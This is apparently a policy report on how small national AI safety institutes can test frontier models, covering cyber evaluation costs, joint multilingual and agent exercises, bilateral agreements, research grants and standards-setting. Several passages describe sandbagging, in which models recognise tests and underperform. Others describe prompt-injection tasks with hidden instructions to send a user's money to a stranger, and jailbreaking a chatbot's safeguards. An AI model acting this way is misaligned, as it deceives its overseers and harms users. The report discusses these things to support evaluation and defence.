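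Even 80 runs would cost very little for an institute with A$7.5 million a year. The cost becomes serious when testers want that precision on every task and every model. The UK institute's basic cyber suite has 71 tasks, so 80 runs of each, at $10 a run, would cost about $57,000 for one model. Testing 20 models a year this way would cost about A$1.6 million, a fifth of the Australian institute's average budget. Five runs per task would cost only about A$100,000 for all 20 models, and would give a decent average across the suite but an imprecise estimate for any single task.

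A small institute should therefore work out how precise a result each decision needs. One genuine success is enough to warn banks that an attack of this kind is now possible. Ten attempts on one exercise are usually too few to show that one model is more dangerous than another. Failures need even more care, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 28% by the same method. A minister who hears only "it failed" may be far too reassured.

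Recording partial progress gets more information out of each expensive run. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 never completed all 32, so these averages distinguish the models better than a count of complete successes would.

Running this exercise fewer times is a better way to save money than cutting the token limit. No model finished it until the UK AI Security Institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. Eighty runs of 10 million tokens would use as many tokens as eight runs of 100 million, but would show no successes. With eight long runs, a model with a 30% success rate would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The Network's guidance does not settle whether cheaper versions of such tests count as good practice, and there is good reason to doubt that they do for long tasks.

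All these figures come from a network with no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so they don't measure the odds of a successful attack on a real company. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now need people or systems that defend the network, which makes the tests much more complex and expensive to build. A small institute may get more from reading the British results well than from building such tests. In April, for example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, used the UK institute's Mythos test in its advice to Australian organisations.

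### Tests that a small institute can afford

Public benchmarks are the easiest place to start. South Korea published its first safety evaluation of a domestic model that handles both text and images in December 2025. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The evaluation gave the testers useful practice, but it is weak evidence about frontier models because both foreign models dated from 2024. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that the Korean institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026. None of the tests took place before release, so a small institute can do a lot of testing without special access.

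Companies can run such comparisons too. *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) reports Kakao's August 2026 announcement that its small Kanana-2 models had beaten Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in an evaluation of harmfulness and bias, with a composite score of 0.70. A composite score doesn't show which harms a model handles badly. A public institute adds most when it publishes the separate results and compares the model with rivals the company would not have picked.

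Tests in local languages cost a little more, because somebody has to write or check the questions, but foreign institutes are unlikely to run them. The Korean telecoms company KT published a benchmark for harms specific to Korean culture. DigitalToday's *KT unveils Korean culture-focused AI safety benchmark KSAFE-MM* reports that the researchers also tried their method on Japanese culture, and that it can produce such tests quickly without cultural experts. That would help a country with few specialists, though people from the culture still need to check that the questions make sense. Canada is paying for research on a related problem, bias against dialects, to make models work better for linguistic minorities.

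An institute could test models on local law in the same way. Lawyers might write 200 questions on tenancy or benefits, agree on the answers and run the set on each model a ministry is considering. They would have to update the answers when the law changed, but the institute could keep using the same software.

A government can also test the whole product it is about to buy. A chatbot's answers depend on its instructions, the documents it can search and any filters around it, so the product may perform badly even if the underlying model tested well. Singapore has specialised in this kind of testing. Its media and technology regulator published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and in 2026 Singapore's institute wrote for the Network about how to test systems rather than models. The institute recommends realistic test conditions, data that represent the actual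 users, and a mix of human and automatic marking. Testers mainly need a copy of the product and time with the staff who will use it.

### Tests that need specialists or partners

Safeguard tests are harder because the result depends on the attacker's skill. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that the UK institute's team got hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A less experienced team might have given up after a day and concluded that the safeguards worked. Two or three good people can do useful work here, especially in languages for which the developer did little safety training, but their failure to break the safeguards is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

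Agent tests need more engineering because testers have to build an environment in which the agent can act, contain the agent, and read long records of what it did. According to Weatherall, Australia's institute is working with the Gradient Institute on risks that arise when several agents interact. The Canadian institute's 13 government-directed projects include work on autonomous agents, and South Korea has evaluated the offensive cyber abilities of models already on the market. A team of 15 could probably run one or two agent projects a year if it can reuse existing environments.

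A small institute can rarely run tests for biological weapons or high-end cyberattacks alone. In biology, the testers must know which answers would really help someone make a weapon. Some of that knowledge is secret, so even the test questions require cleared staff and protected storage. A proper human uplift test also needs many volunteers, some working with the model and some without it, and perhaps a laboratory. The UK institute tested models in chemistry, biology and cyber for about two years before publishing its first public trends report, which the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

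South Korea shows the difference between recognising these risks and being able to test for them. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives help with chemical or biological weapons as an example of the risks under international discussion, and the institute will define which of those risks need national management. A few experts can do that, but testing models for the risks would take much more.

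An institute can borrow some of the expertise it lacks from other government agencies in its country. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* names the Australian Signals Directorate and the national science agency, CSIRO, as technical partners. A cyber agency may already have a practice network and staff with security clearances, so the institute might need to supply only the AI engineers. Several countries can also split the work of larger tests.

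### Why results go out of date or mislead

Developers release new models faster than a small team can study them. Soon after the UK institute reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version under the same name and got different results. An institute that needs three months for each evaluation will often describe a model that the developer has already replaced. It can shorten the delay by keeping a small set of tests ready to run within days and saving longer ones for models that do unusually well.

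Even hard tests can become too easy as models improve. Before April 2025, no model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then passed almost every attempt at the longest tasks in the basic suite, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the institute could no longer calculate how long a task the best models could handle, because they hardly ever failed. The institute said it was developing tougher tests, including simulated networks with active defences. A small institute should expect to pay for new tasks every year, because if it spends its whole first budget on one difficult test, it may have nothing useful to run two years later.

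Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Weatherall mentions experiments in which AI systems recognised that they were being tested and underperformed, which could hide a dangerous skill. Behaving better than usual during a safety test could also hide a bad tendency. The UK's AI Security Institute studies whether models recognise tests, and in April 2026 it published work on what agents can learn about the environment that confines them.

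There is no reliable way to stop models from recognising tests. Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work, read the records for signs that the model may have recognised the test, and check whether it suddenly does worse on questions that resemble a well-known test for dangerous capabilities. Borrowed public tests may be the easiest to recognise because descriptions of them are widely available online. A dangerous result is therefore more informative than a reassuring one, because it shows that the model can do something harmful, while a model that does nothing harmful may have recognised the test.

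### Buying tests from outside

An institute that needs a difficult cyber test twice a year could pay an outside evaluator to run it. One such company, Irregular, has its own private tasks for testing models' cyber abilities. It also offers tests that follow an attack through several connected stages, which Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* presents as a better measure of risk than isolated tasks. Irregular has a commercial interest in that claim, but the UK institute thought well enough of the company to work with it. In their joint study of token limits, each ran its own tasks, and both found that models showed more ability with larger limits. Because the two sets of tasks gave the same result, the evidence is stronger than either could have produced alone.

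A customer pays mostly for the people who wrote the tasks and keep them working, and computing is a small part of the price. With runs limited to 1,000 steps, Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. For a small institute, buying tests may still be much cheaper than hiring a permanent cyber team and building a secure network it would seldom use.

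The institute loses some control in return. An evaluator that also works for AI developers has a reason not to offend them, and if it keeps its tasks secret, the government has to trust results it can't fully check. The contract should let the institute choose the model and the limits, see the record of every run, repeat some runs and publish the findings. At least one person at the institute must know enough to notice a bad setup; otherwise the government would depend on the evaluator much as it previously depended on the developer.

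Buying tests from an outside firm makes most sense for cyber ranges and specialised agent tests, where several countries need much the same thing. It makes less sense for tests involving local languages, local law and public services, because the firm would have to learn what the government's own staff already know. Buying a test also doesn't give the institute access to a restricted model. The developer would still have to give the evaluator access, and might reasonably refuse to let a contractor run its model with the safeguards off.

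## Joint testing, partnerships and research funding

A small institute that cannot afford to build or buy a test can share the work with other governments. Members of the Network have run three published testing exercises together. Some governments have also signed bilateral agreements or jointly funded research. Most of these arrangements give a small institute methods, findings and contacts, but few give it access to restricted models.

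### The multilingual exercise

After a pilot in November 2024, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The Network announced this second exercise in February 2025. Singapore led it, although the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* credits Japan as a co-leader. Australia took part nine months before it announced an institute, which shows that a country can join such work without one. Australia borrowed experts from the national science agency, a university, the Gradient Institute and two private firms, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

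*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers took 699 English prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated them into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Each institute checked those judgements in its own languages, using a guide from Singapore, and human verdicts overrode the model's.

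Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, English had a lower acceptance rate than the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and about 14 for the other.

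The judge model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what kind of sample would work. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

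Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was pointless because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Gaps in the models' abilities also caused problems. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so its score is a poor measure of its safety in Cantonese. Reviewers who knew neither the language nor the country would probably have missed both problems.

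The scores are weak evidence. They come from a single run in each language, and one person judged all the Farsi answers. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which scores belonged to which model, so a ministry could not use them to choose between the two. The prompts remain useful because Singapore published them with its free Moonshot software, and any institute can run them on newer models.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, cited the exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* as one piece of evidence that safety training can weaken in other languages. This suggests that the companies read the work, but not that any of them changed a model because of it.

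### The agent exercise

The July 2025 exercise was more difficult because it tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

The tests for fraud and data leaks had two agents attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A few were careless requests, such as posting a batch of tweets that included a password. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

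The larger, closed-weight agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight agent passed about 23%. These rates reflect incompetence as well as danger, because an agent could fail without doing any harm. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, and in some cases so did being unable to use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks.

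Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. Canada's reviewers found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, since tools failed much more often there. If they are right, agents will become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The institutes had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. Some simulated tools were also so unrealistic that agents noticed. One agent invented personal details for a fake American social security application, then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly.

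The exercise used two judge models, and both made more mistakes than the single judge in the multilingual exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human checks matter most in those languages.

For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle, then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Additional attempts reduced the uncertainty until about the fifth, after which they helped little. A team with little money could therefore start with five attempts per task on similar tests and run more only for important comparisons.

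Reading the records of failed attempts revealed more than changing the settings did. The instructions for one puzzle named the file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The puzzles could still be solved despite those faults, but testers who looked only at the scores would have attributed all of these failures to the models.

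Some of the other advice soon went out of date. In the exercise, success rates had almost stopped rising by 1 million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million raised them very little. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might behave differently, and the UK institute's March 2026 study of token limits confirmed that they did. The exercise's list of key findings also swaps the two models when it describes the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so the detailed results are a safer source for that finding.

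*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the Network has published no joint exercise since. The Network's main product in 2026 was written guidance on evaluation, which is probably what Britain's technology secretary had promised for July. Guidance is cheaper to produce than a joint test and reaches countries that took no part. But people found several of the problems in the agent exercise, such as the mismatched tools, only because they had to run the tests and read the results.

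### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what all ten Network members had done and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran some tests of its own in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the agent exercise. Canada and Kenya helped with translation, review and analysis, but there is no record of either running a model in any exercise. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks that covered local risks, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments.

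Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not enable an institute to evaluate models independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They acknowledge that their evidence that control over equipment brings independence is partly circular, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also can't tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative. National wealth alone does not explain the division of roles, since Canada is a rich country.

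Lack of access to the models is probably not the main explanation either, since most of the models in the two later exercises were open-weight, and both Moonshot and Britain's Inspect software are free. More likely, some institutes lacked the staff or time, or everyone agreed to let one team run the tests under the same conditions. Having one team run the tests removes one source of differences between the results, but an institute that only reviews answers gets no practice in setting up a model to perform at its best, which is the skill new teams most need.

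An institute could get both benefits by repeating its part of the test after the leader has finished. France did something similar in the agent exercise. Its testers ran the tasks on a model they hosted themselves and noticed that the standard instructions required the judge model to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. They wrote a simpler version that also recorded whether the tools had failed. South Korea tried models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually had higher pass rates. Neither variation needed a restricted model, and both covered something the main exercise had not.

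### Agreements with Britain

Australia and Canada have each recently made an agreement with Britain that is broader but less specific than a testing exercise. Ministers signed the Australian agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. On 13 October, Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 partnership, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The table compares what the governments announced. The full text of the Australian memorandum may contain more detail than the press release.

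| Subject | UK and Australia | UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier models can do | Share information | Regular exchanges, with secure channels for sensitive reports |
| Evaluation methods | Develop international best practice together | Regular exchanges |
| Research | Share findings and study emerging risks | Draw on Canadian research and British testing expertise |
| Standards | Not mentioned | Work on compatible standards |
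| Staff exchanges | Possible | To be explored |
| Coordinated evaluations | Not mentioned | To be explored |
| Shared access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Money | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both agreements mainly commit the two sides to exchanging knowledge. Neither announcement sets a number of joint tests, a deadline or a sum of money, so it would be hard to show that either government had broken its promise. Staff exchanges may be the most useful item for a small institute, though they may also be the least certain, since Britain has promised Canada only to explore them. An Australian or Canadian engineer who spent six months in London could learn how the British team sets up difficult tests and handles dangerous results, and would take those skills home. But a team of 15 would have to work without that engineer for half a year.

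Neither announcement mentions shared access to models, which is not surprising, since developers' agreements with Britain don't necessarily extend to its partners. The renewal with Canada also came two days after the first report that the White House had dropped its objection to British testing of new American models, and passing those models to a third country could easily have revived the objection. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States did cover shared access, but both countries had their own agreements with developers.

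Secrecy also limits the sharing of results. Canada and Britain plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada could then receive findings that Britain would never publish, such as the details of how a model attacks a computer network, if its institute has staff with the right clearances. Of the ten Network members that the AI Security Institute lists, only Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU would need separate arrangements.

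This probably helps explain why the joint exercises used only public prompts and puzzles. Ten governments can openly discuss a test about copyright or phishing, but all of them would have to protect the questions and answers in a test about making a pathogen, and one careless participant could expose the others' work. Joint testing is therefore easier for moderate risks, which a small institute could largely test for alone, than for the severe risks where it most needs help.

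### Paying researchers instead

A government can also pay universities to do work that its institute can't. Canada has relied on this more than most. Of the C$50 million with which its institute began, C$27 million went to CIFAR to run an independent research programme. The programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in its first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). If CIFAR has to spend its C$27 million within the institute's five-year budget, it will need to award grants about twice as fast.

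The average project received C$200,000, roughly what one junior specialist might cost an institute for a year. That money can support much more work at a university, because universities presumably pay most of the programme's more than 55 experts. One project at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, studies the risks of companion chatbots and develops protections for vulnerable users. Another is building a system to help civil society groups detect organised disinformation.

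Grants can pay for evaluations as well. The Vector Institute in Toronto used its funding to compare the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. A small government team would struggle to fit such a broad, careful comparison between urgent requests from ministers. A university is less suited to testing a restricted model, because a developer that hesitates to give a government institute a version without safeguards is unlikely to give it to a professor. The government also needs someone who can judge whether an academic result applies to the model it is worried about. Grants can therefore replace much of an institute's research, but not its advice or confidential testing.

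Canada has also put C$1 million into the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK institute. The fund supports alignment research, which is work on making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. When the Government of Canada (2025) announced the contribution, the fund had C$29 million (£15.9 million) from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The project offers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing power for experiments and access to private investors for commercial ideas.

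Canada's share is only about 3% of that total, but most of it is going to researchers at home. CIFAR chose four Canadian projects. Each receives C$165,000 for one year and may be funded for a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000, so the rest of the C$1 million could extend two of them. Canada gains mainly the specialised computing and expert support that come with the grants through the partnership. A small country could copy this approach without designing a research programme or finding reviewers in every field.

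One of the four projects could directly help institutes that test models. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying how to estimate the risk of very rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test with a few hundred prompts will almost certainly miss it, but it will happen repeatedly in a product with millions of users. Better statistical methods might let a small team estimate such risks without paying for a huge number of test runs. The other three projects apply game theory to groups of AI agents, examine whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour, and use data from simulated physics to study how models learn.

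Canada's latest grant is more of a response to events. On 3 December 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the institute to research cyber defence. Global News (2026) reported that an apparent attack on federal systems days earlier had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. The research is meant to help officials understand attacks that use AI and detect new ones earlier. C$2 million is a fifth of the institute's original annual budget, so it could support a serious project. But the research will take months to produce a usable tool, and the government will need other defences in the meantime.

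### The larger bet on LawZero

Canada and Germany are putting far more money into building a different kind of AI. According to CityNews, Solomon announced in September 2026 that the two countries would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to design a system that is trustworthy from the start, instead of adding safeguards to one that may not be.

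If the sum is in Canadian dollars, the maximum is six times the Canadian institute's original five-year budget and 125 times what CIFAR awarded in 2025. The gap is partly due to building an advanced AI system costing much more than testing one. The actual investment could also be much smaller than the "up to" figure, and CityNews does not explain how the two countries will divide the cost.

The investment makes most sense as a way to reduce dependence on foreign companies. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, described his country's alliance with Canada on AI as "very much" about not depending on the United States or China. If LawZero succeeds, the two governments will have supported an alternative that neither country could easily have paid for alone. But the new approach may not work, or may never match the commercial models that people want to use. Even if it succeeds, the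 governments will still need an institute to find out what other companies' models can do.

### A technology stability board

In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a larger common body, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon later said the board would evaluate AI models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He discussed the idea with his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies.

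A common board could help small institutes by employing specialists that no single member could afford, running each severe test once instead of ten times, and giving smaller countries a say in which risks to examine. Developers might also rather deal with one secure laboratory than with a dozen governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warnings, so there is some political support in Europe.

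Governments can apply the Financial Stability Board's recommendations to the banks they supervise, but the middle powers that support an AI board do not supervise the main AI developers. To test models before release, the board would need those companies to cooperate, and probably the US government to allow it. President Trump has dismissed the growing calls for AI regulation as a hoax. A board without the United States could still test open-weight models and share warnings, but the Network's members can already do both.

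Agreement has also been slower than the technology's development. On 3 December, more than two months after Carney's proposal, Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed. OpenAI released or tested several new models in roughly the same period. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may offer another chance, since its government has promised to put AI at the centre of the programme. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, an agreement there would be more valuable but much harder to reach.

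In the meantime, supporters could start smaller, with three or four institutes sharing one secure laboratory for biological or cyber tests. Each would pay part of the cost and send a few staff. They would still have to agree on who could see the results, but this should be easier for four governments that already trust each other than for twenty. Britain and Canada plan to explore coordinated evaluations, which could lead to such an arrangement, though neither government has announced one.

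### The Paris Call

In November 2026, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Cohere, agreed on a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards.

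This goes further than the agreements with Britain in that the developers themselves signed it. An institute in a country that signed can point to a public promise when it asks Anthropic or OpenAI for a model. The promise may also make refusal more embarrassing, especially if the institute publishes a list of its requests.

But the declaration has large gaps. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, although they still can. Britain, Germany and Australia were not among the six governments either. Scott found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The American government could also ask an American company that had signed to withhold a model, as the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do in September.

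Unless the full declaration is more specific, the promise of "some" independent testing leaves the most important choice, who does the testing, to the companies. A developer could keep the promise by inviting only a private auditor or the UK institute. Finland or Norway would then learn only what those testers decided to share. To secure access for their own institutes, the governments that signed would have to agree with each company on which institutes may test its models, how long before release, and whether the safeguards will be switched off for testing.

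## Writing standards and guidance

An institute can help write common technical standards, like those promised in the Paris Call, without access to a restricted model and without buying much computing power. According to Araujo and colleagues, the institutes' work on standards ranges from voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States to texts that feed directly into regulation in the EU.

### From a test procedure to a legal duty

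People use the word "standard" for documents with very different force. Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's email, and a message with a hidden instruction might make it forward confidential files to a stranger. A testing protocol for measuring that risk specifies which messages to send, how often to repeat each one and what counts as a failure. Government guidance advises companies to run such tests and act on the results. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are a broad example of guidance, with appendices that give companies practical examples of how to apply the general principles (Minoda, 2026, *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business*).

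A recognised standards body publishes a formal standard after experts have drafted it and the body's members have approved it. A standard for the email assistant might specify the test method so that two laboratories get comparable results. A company can normally ignore a protocol, guidance or a formal standard without breaking the law, but if it ignores a legal duty to test the assistant, it could be fined or have to withdraw the product.

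An institute's guidance can become binding over time. The institute might write a protocol for its own tests and recommend it to companies. The national standards body might then propose it as an international standard, and a regulator might later require companies to follow that standard. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that voluntary standards can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. The process can also start with the law. In the EU, the AI Act sets general requirements and European standards bodies write the details. But a test that needs changing every six months is probably better left as guidance.

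Standards also differ in what they cover. When Fort wrote, standards bodies had worked mostly on common terminology and had recently moved on to how organisations manage risk. They had done less on measuring and testing AI systems, where the institutes have the most to offer. Testing standards matter because a company could follow a good management standard, with clear responsibilities and careful records, and still release a model with weak safeguards.

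### How a formal standard gets adopted

The most established venue is SC 42, a joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In August 2024 it had 39 participating countries, 31 published standards and 35 in development. Each country's national standards body casts its single vote, so an institute has no seat and has to advise that body or get one of its own experts nominated to a drafting group. In India, for example, a national "mirror committee" gives the country's opinion on SC 42 drafts, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards.

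ISO/IEC (2026) introduced the first single set of procedures for both organisations. The table combines those procedures with ISO's summary of the voting and with typical times from training material by Standard Norge, the Norwegian standards body.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or other authorised proposer asks for a new standard | A majority of participating countries, at least five of which must name experts | 12-week vote |
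| Working draft | Experts write the text | The experts, by consensus | Varies |
| Committee draft | Participating countries comment | The committee, by consensus | 8 weeks, but the committee can skip it |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO members can comment and vote | Two-thirds of participating countries must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative | 8 weeks for translation and 12 for the vote |
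| Final draft | Members vote yes or no | Same thresholds as for the enquiry draft | 8 weeks, but skipped by default |

If all 39 countries voted, 20 could start a project and 26 would have to approve the draft. Ten votes against would block the draft if no country outside the 39 took part. A group of small countries can therefore block a draft, but would need many more allies to pass one.

Translation and voting take 48 weeks if the committee skips nothing. According to Standard Norge, the whole process can take up to 36 months by the default route and as little as nine by the shortest. ISO/IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend trying out a draft method together doesn't count towards the limit. This exemption could be useful for AI tests,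 since the Network's joint exercises found some faults only when several teams ran the same tasks.

### Three ways for institutes to cooperate

Fort proposes three models of cooperation and judges them on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness is how quickly participants can write and revise a standard. Legitimacy depends on whether enough countries and interested groups take part for others to trust the result.

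| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven original signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global participation through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

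In the Seoul model, the institutes would write standards for themselves through the Network. A small group of like-minded countries can agree quickly and put their research straight into the text. But China and others may reject rules written by a club of mostly rich countries, and the traditional standards bodies may resent the competition. Most of the institutes would also need more staff and a wider mandate. The Network's written guidance on evaluation is a modest step toward this model.

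Under the second model, the United States and China would try to agree on a safety baseline. Other countries would probably copy whatever the two agreed on. But the talks would probably be private and exclude most of the world. Negotiators would also have to overcome American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies and Chinese reluctance to join a forum full of American allies. A middle power could do little except mediate.

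The SC 42 model is the easiest to start because the committee already exists. It also includes countries without an institute, such as Rwanda and the Philippines. But it is slow, and its technical knowledge is limited because most national delegates are general standards specialists who rely on people at home for advice. If that advice comes mainly from companies, the companies may end up deciding the national position. Fort argues that institutes could prevent this by becoming the main advisers on AI.

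The ratings are Fort's judgements, and one of the examples, interpretability research, looks premature. This research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, and an American government plan that Fort cites lists it among the subjects that still need basic scientific work. But the approaches can be combined, as Fort suggests. Institutes could draft and revise a test through the Network, then send it to SC 42 once the method had stopped changing.

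### Why this work suits a small state

In SC 42, Singapore's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A small country can also influence the agenda, because its national body can propose a standard. ISO/IEC expects the proposer to provide a first draft if possible and to nominate a project leader, so an institute with a well-tested method can write the draft that other countries work from. World Trade Organization rules also give international standards a special status, so a government that bases a domestic rule on an international standard may find it easier to defend that rule against complaints from trading partners.

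The main costs are experts' time and travel. Two specialists at A$280,000 each would cost about 7.5% of the Australian institute's average annual budget. They would need some computing to check that a proposed test works, but far less than a programme of frontier evaluations would.

A government can also use its own purchases to give force to voluntary standards and guidance. Suppose a tax office wants to buy an AI assistant that a local firm has built on an American model. The tender could require the firm to run the institute's tests in the national language, hand over the full results and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The American developer would not have to sign anything, but the local firm would have a reason to choose a model that passes.

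A frontier developer is unlikely to retrain a model to win one small government's order. Passing a test would be worth more to the developer if ten governments asked for it, which is a good reason to use a shared standard instead of a national one. Private buyers can make similar demands. The Japanese institute's guides for companies that appoint a chief AI officer, published in March 2026, cover procurement as well as evaluation and oversight.

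Procurement affects only the products a government buys, so it offers little protection against a model that criminals use. A strict test may also leave the ministry with nothing to buy, which would tempt officials to waive it.

### Who writes the text and who follows it

Equal votes don't give countries equal influence over the drafting. Working group members act as individual experts, and large companies and countries can afford to send more of them. By the time countries vote, those experts have already made most of the technical choices. Fort describes the main standards bodies as industry-led and says participants in the IEEE, another important body, are disproportionately American. The American National Standards Institute also provides SC 42's secretariat, according to ISO. Groups such as Consumers International can offset the companies' influence a little by proposing standards and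 commenting on drafts, but they can't vote. A national institute could not get the same status, because ISO/IEC requires organisations with that status to be multinational.

Formal standards also lag behind the models. Three years is a long time when the Network's advice on token limits for testing agents went out of date in about eight months. Committees typically revise a published standard every five years, although they can start sooner. Formal standards are therefore best suited to things that change slowly, such as how to report the number of test runs or how to check an AI grader against human reviewers. They are poorly suited to a list of current jailbreaks, which would be out of date before the first vote.

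ISO and IEC sell their standards, so a small company may have to pay just to find out what a standard recommends. An institute can publish its guidance for free.

Even free, up-to-date standards and guidance may change nothing, because developers can ignore them or adopt only the convenient parts. Binding duties in the EU, and those planned in Australia, could make some of them harder to ignore. Elsewhere, much depends on whether customers ask developers to follow them.

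### Singapore's testing framework

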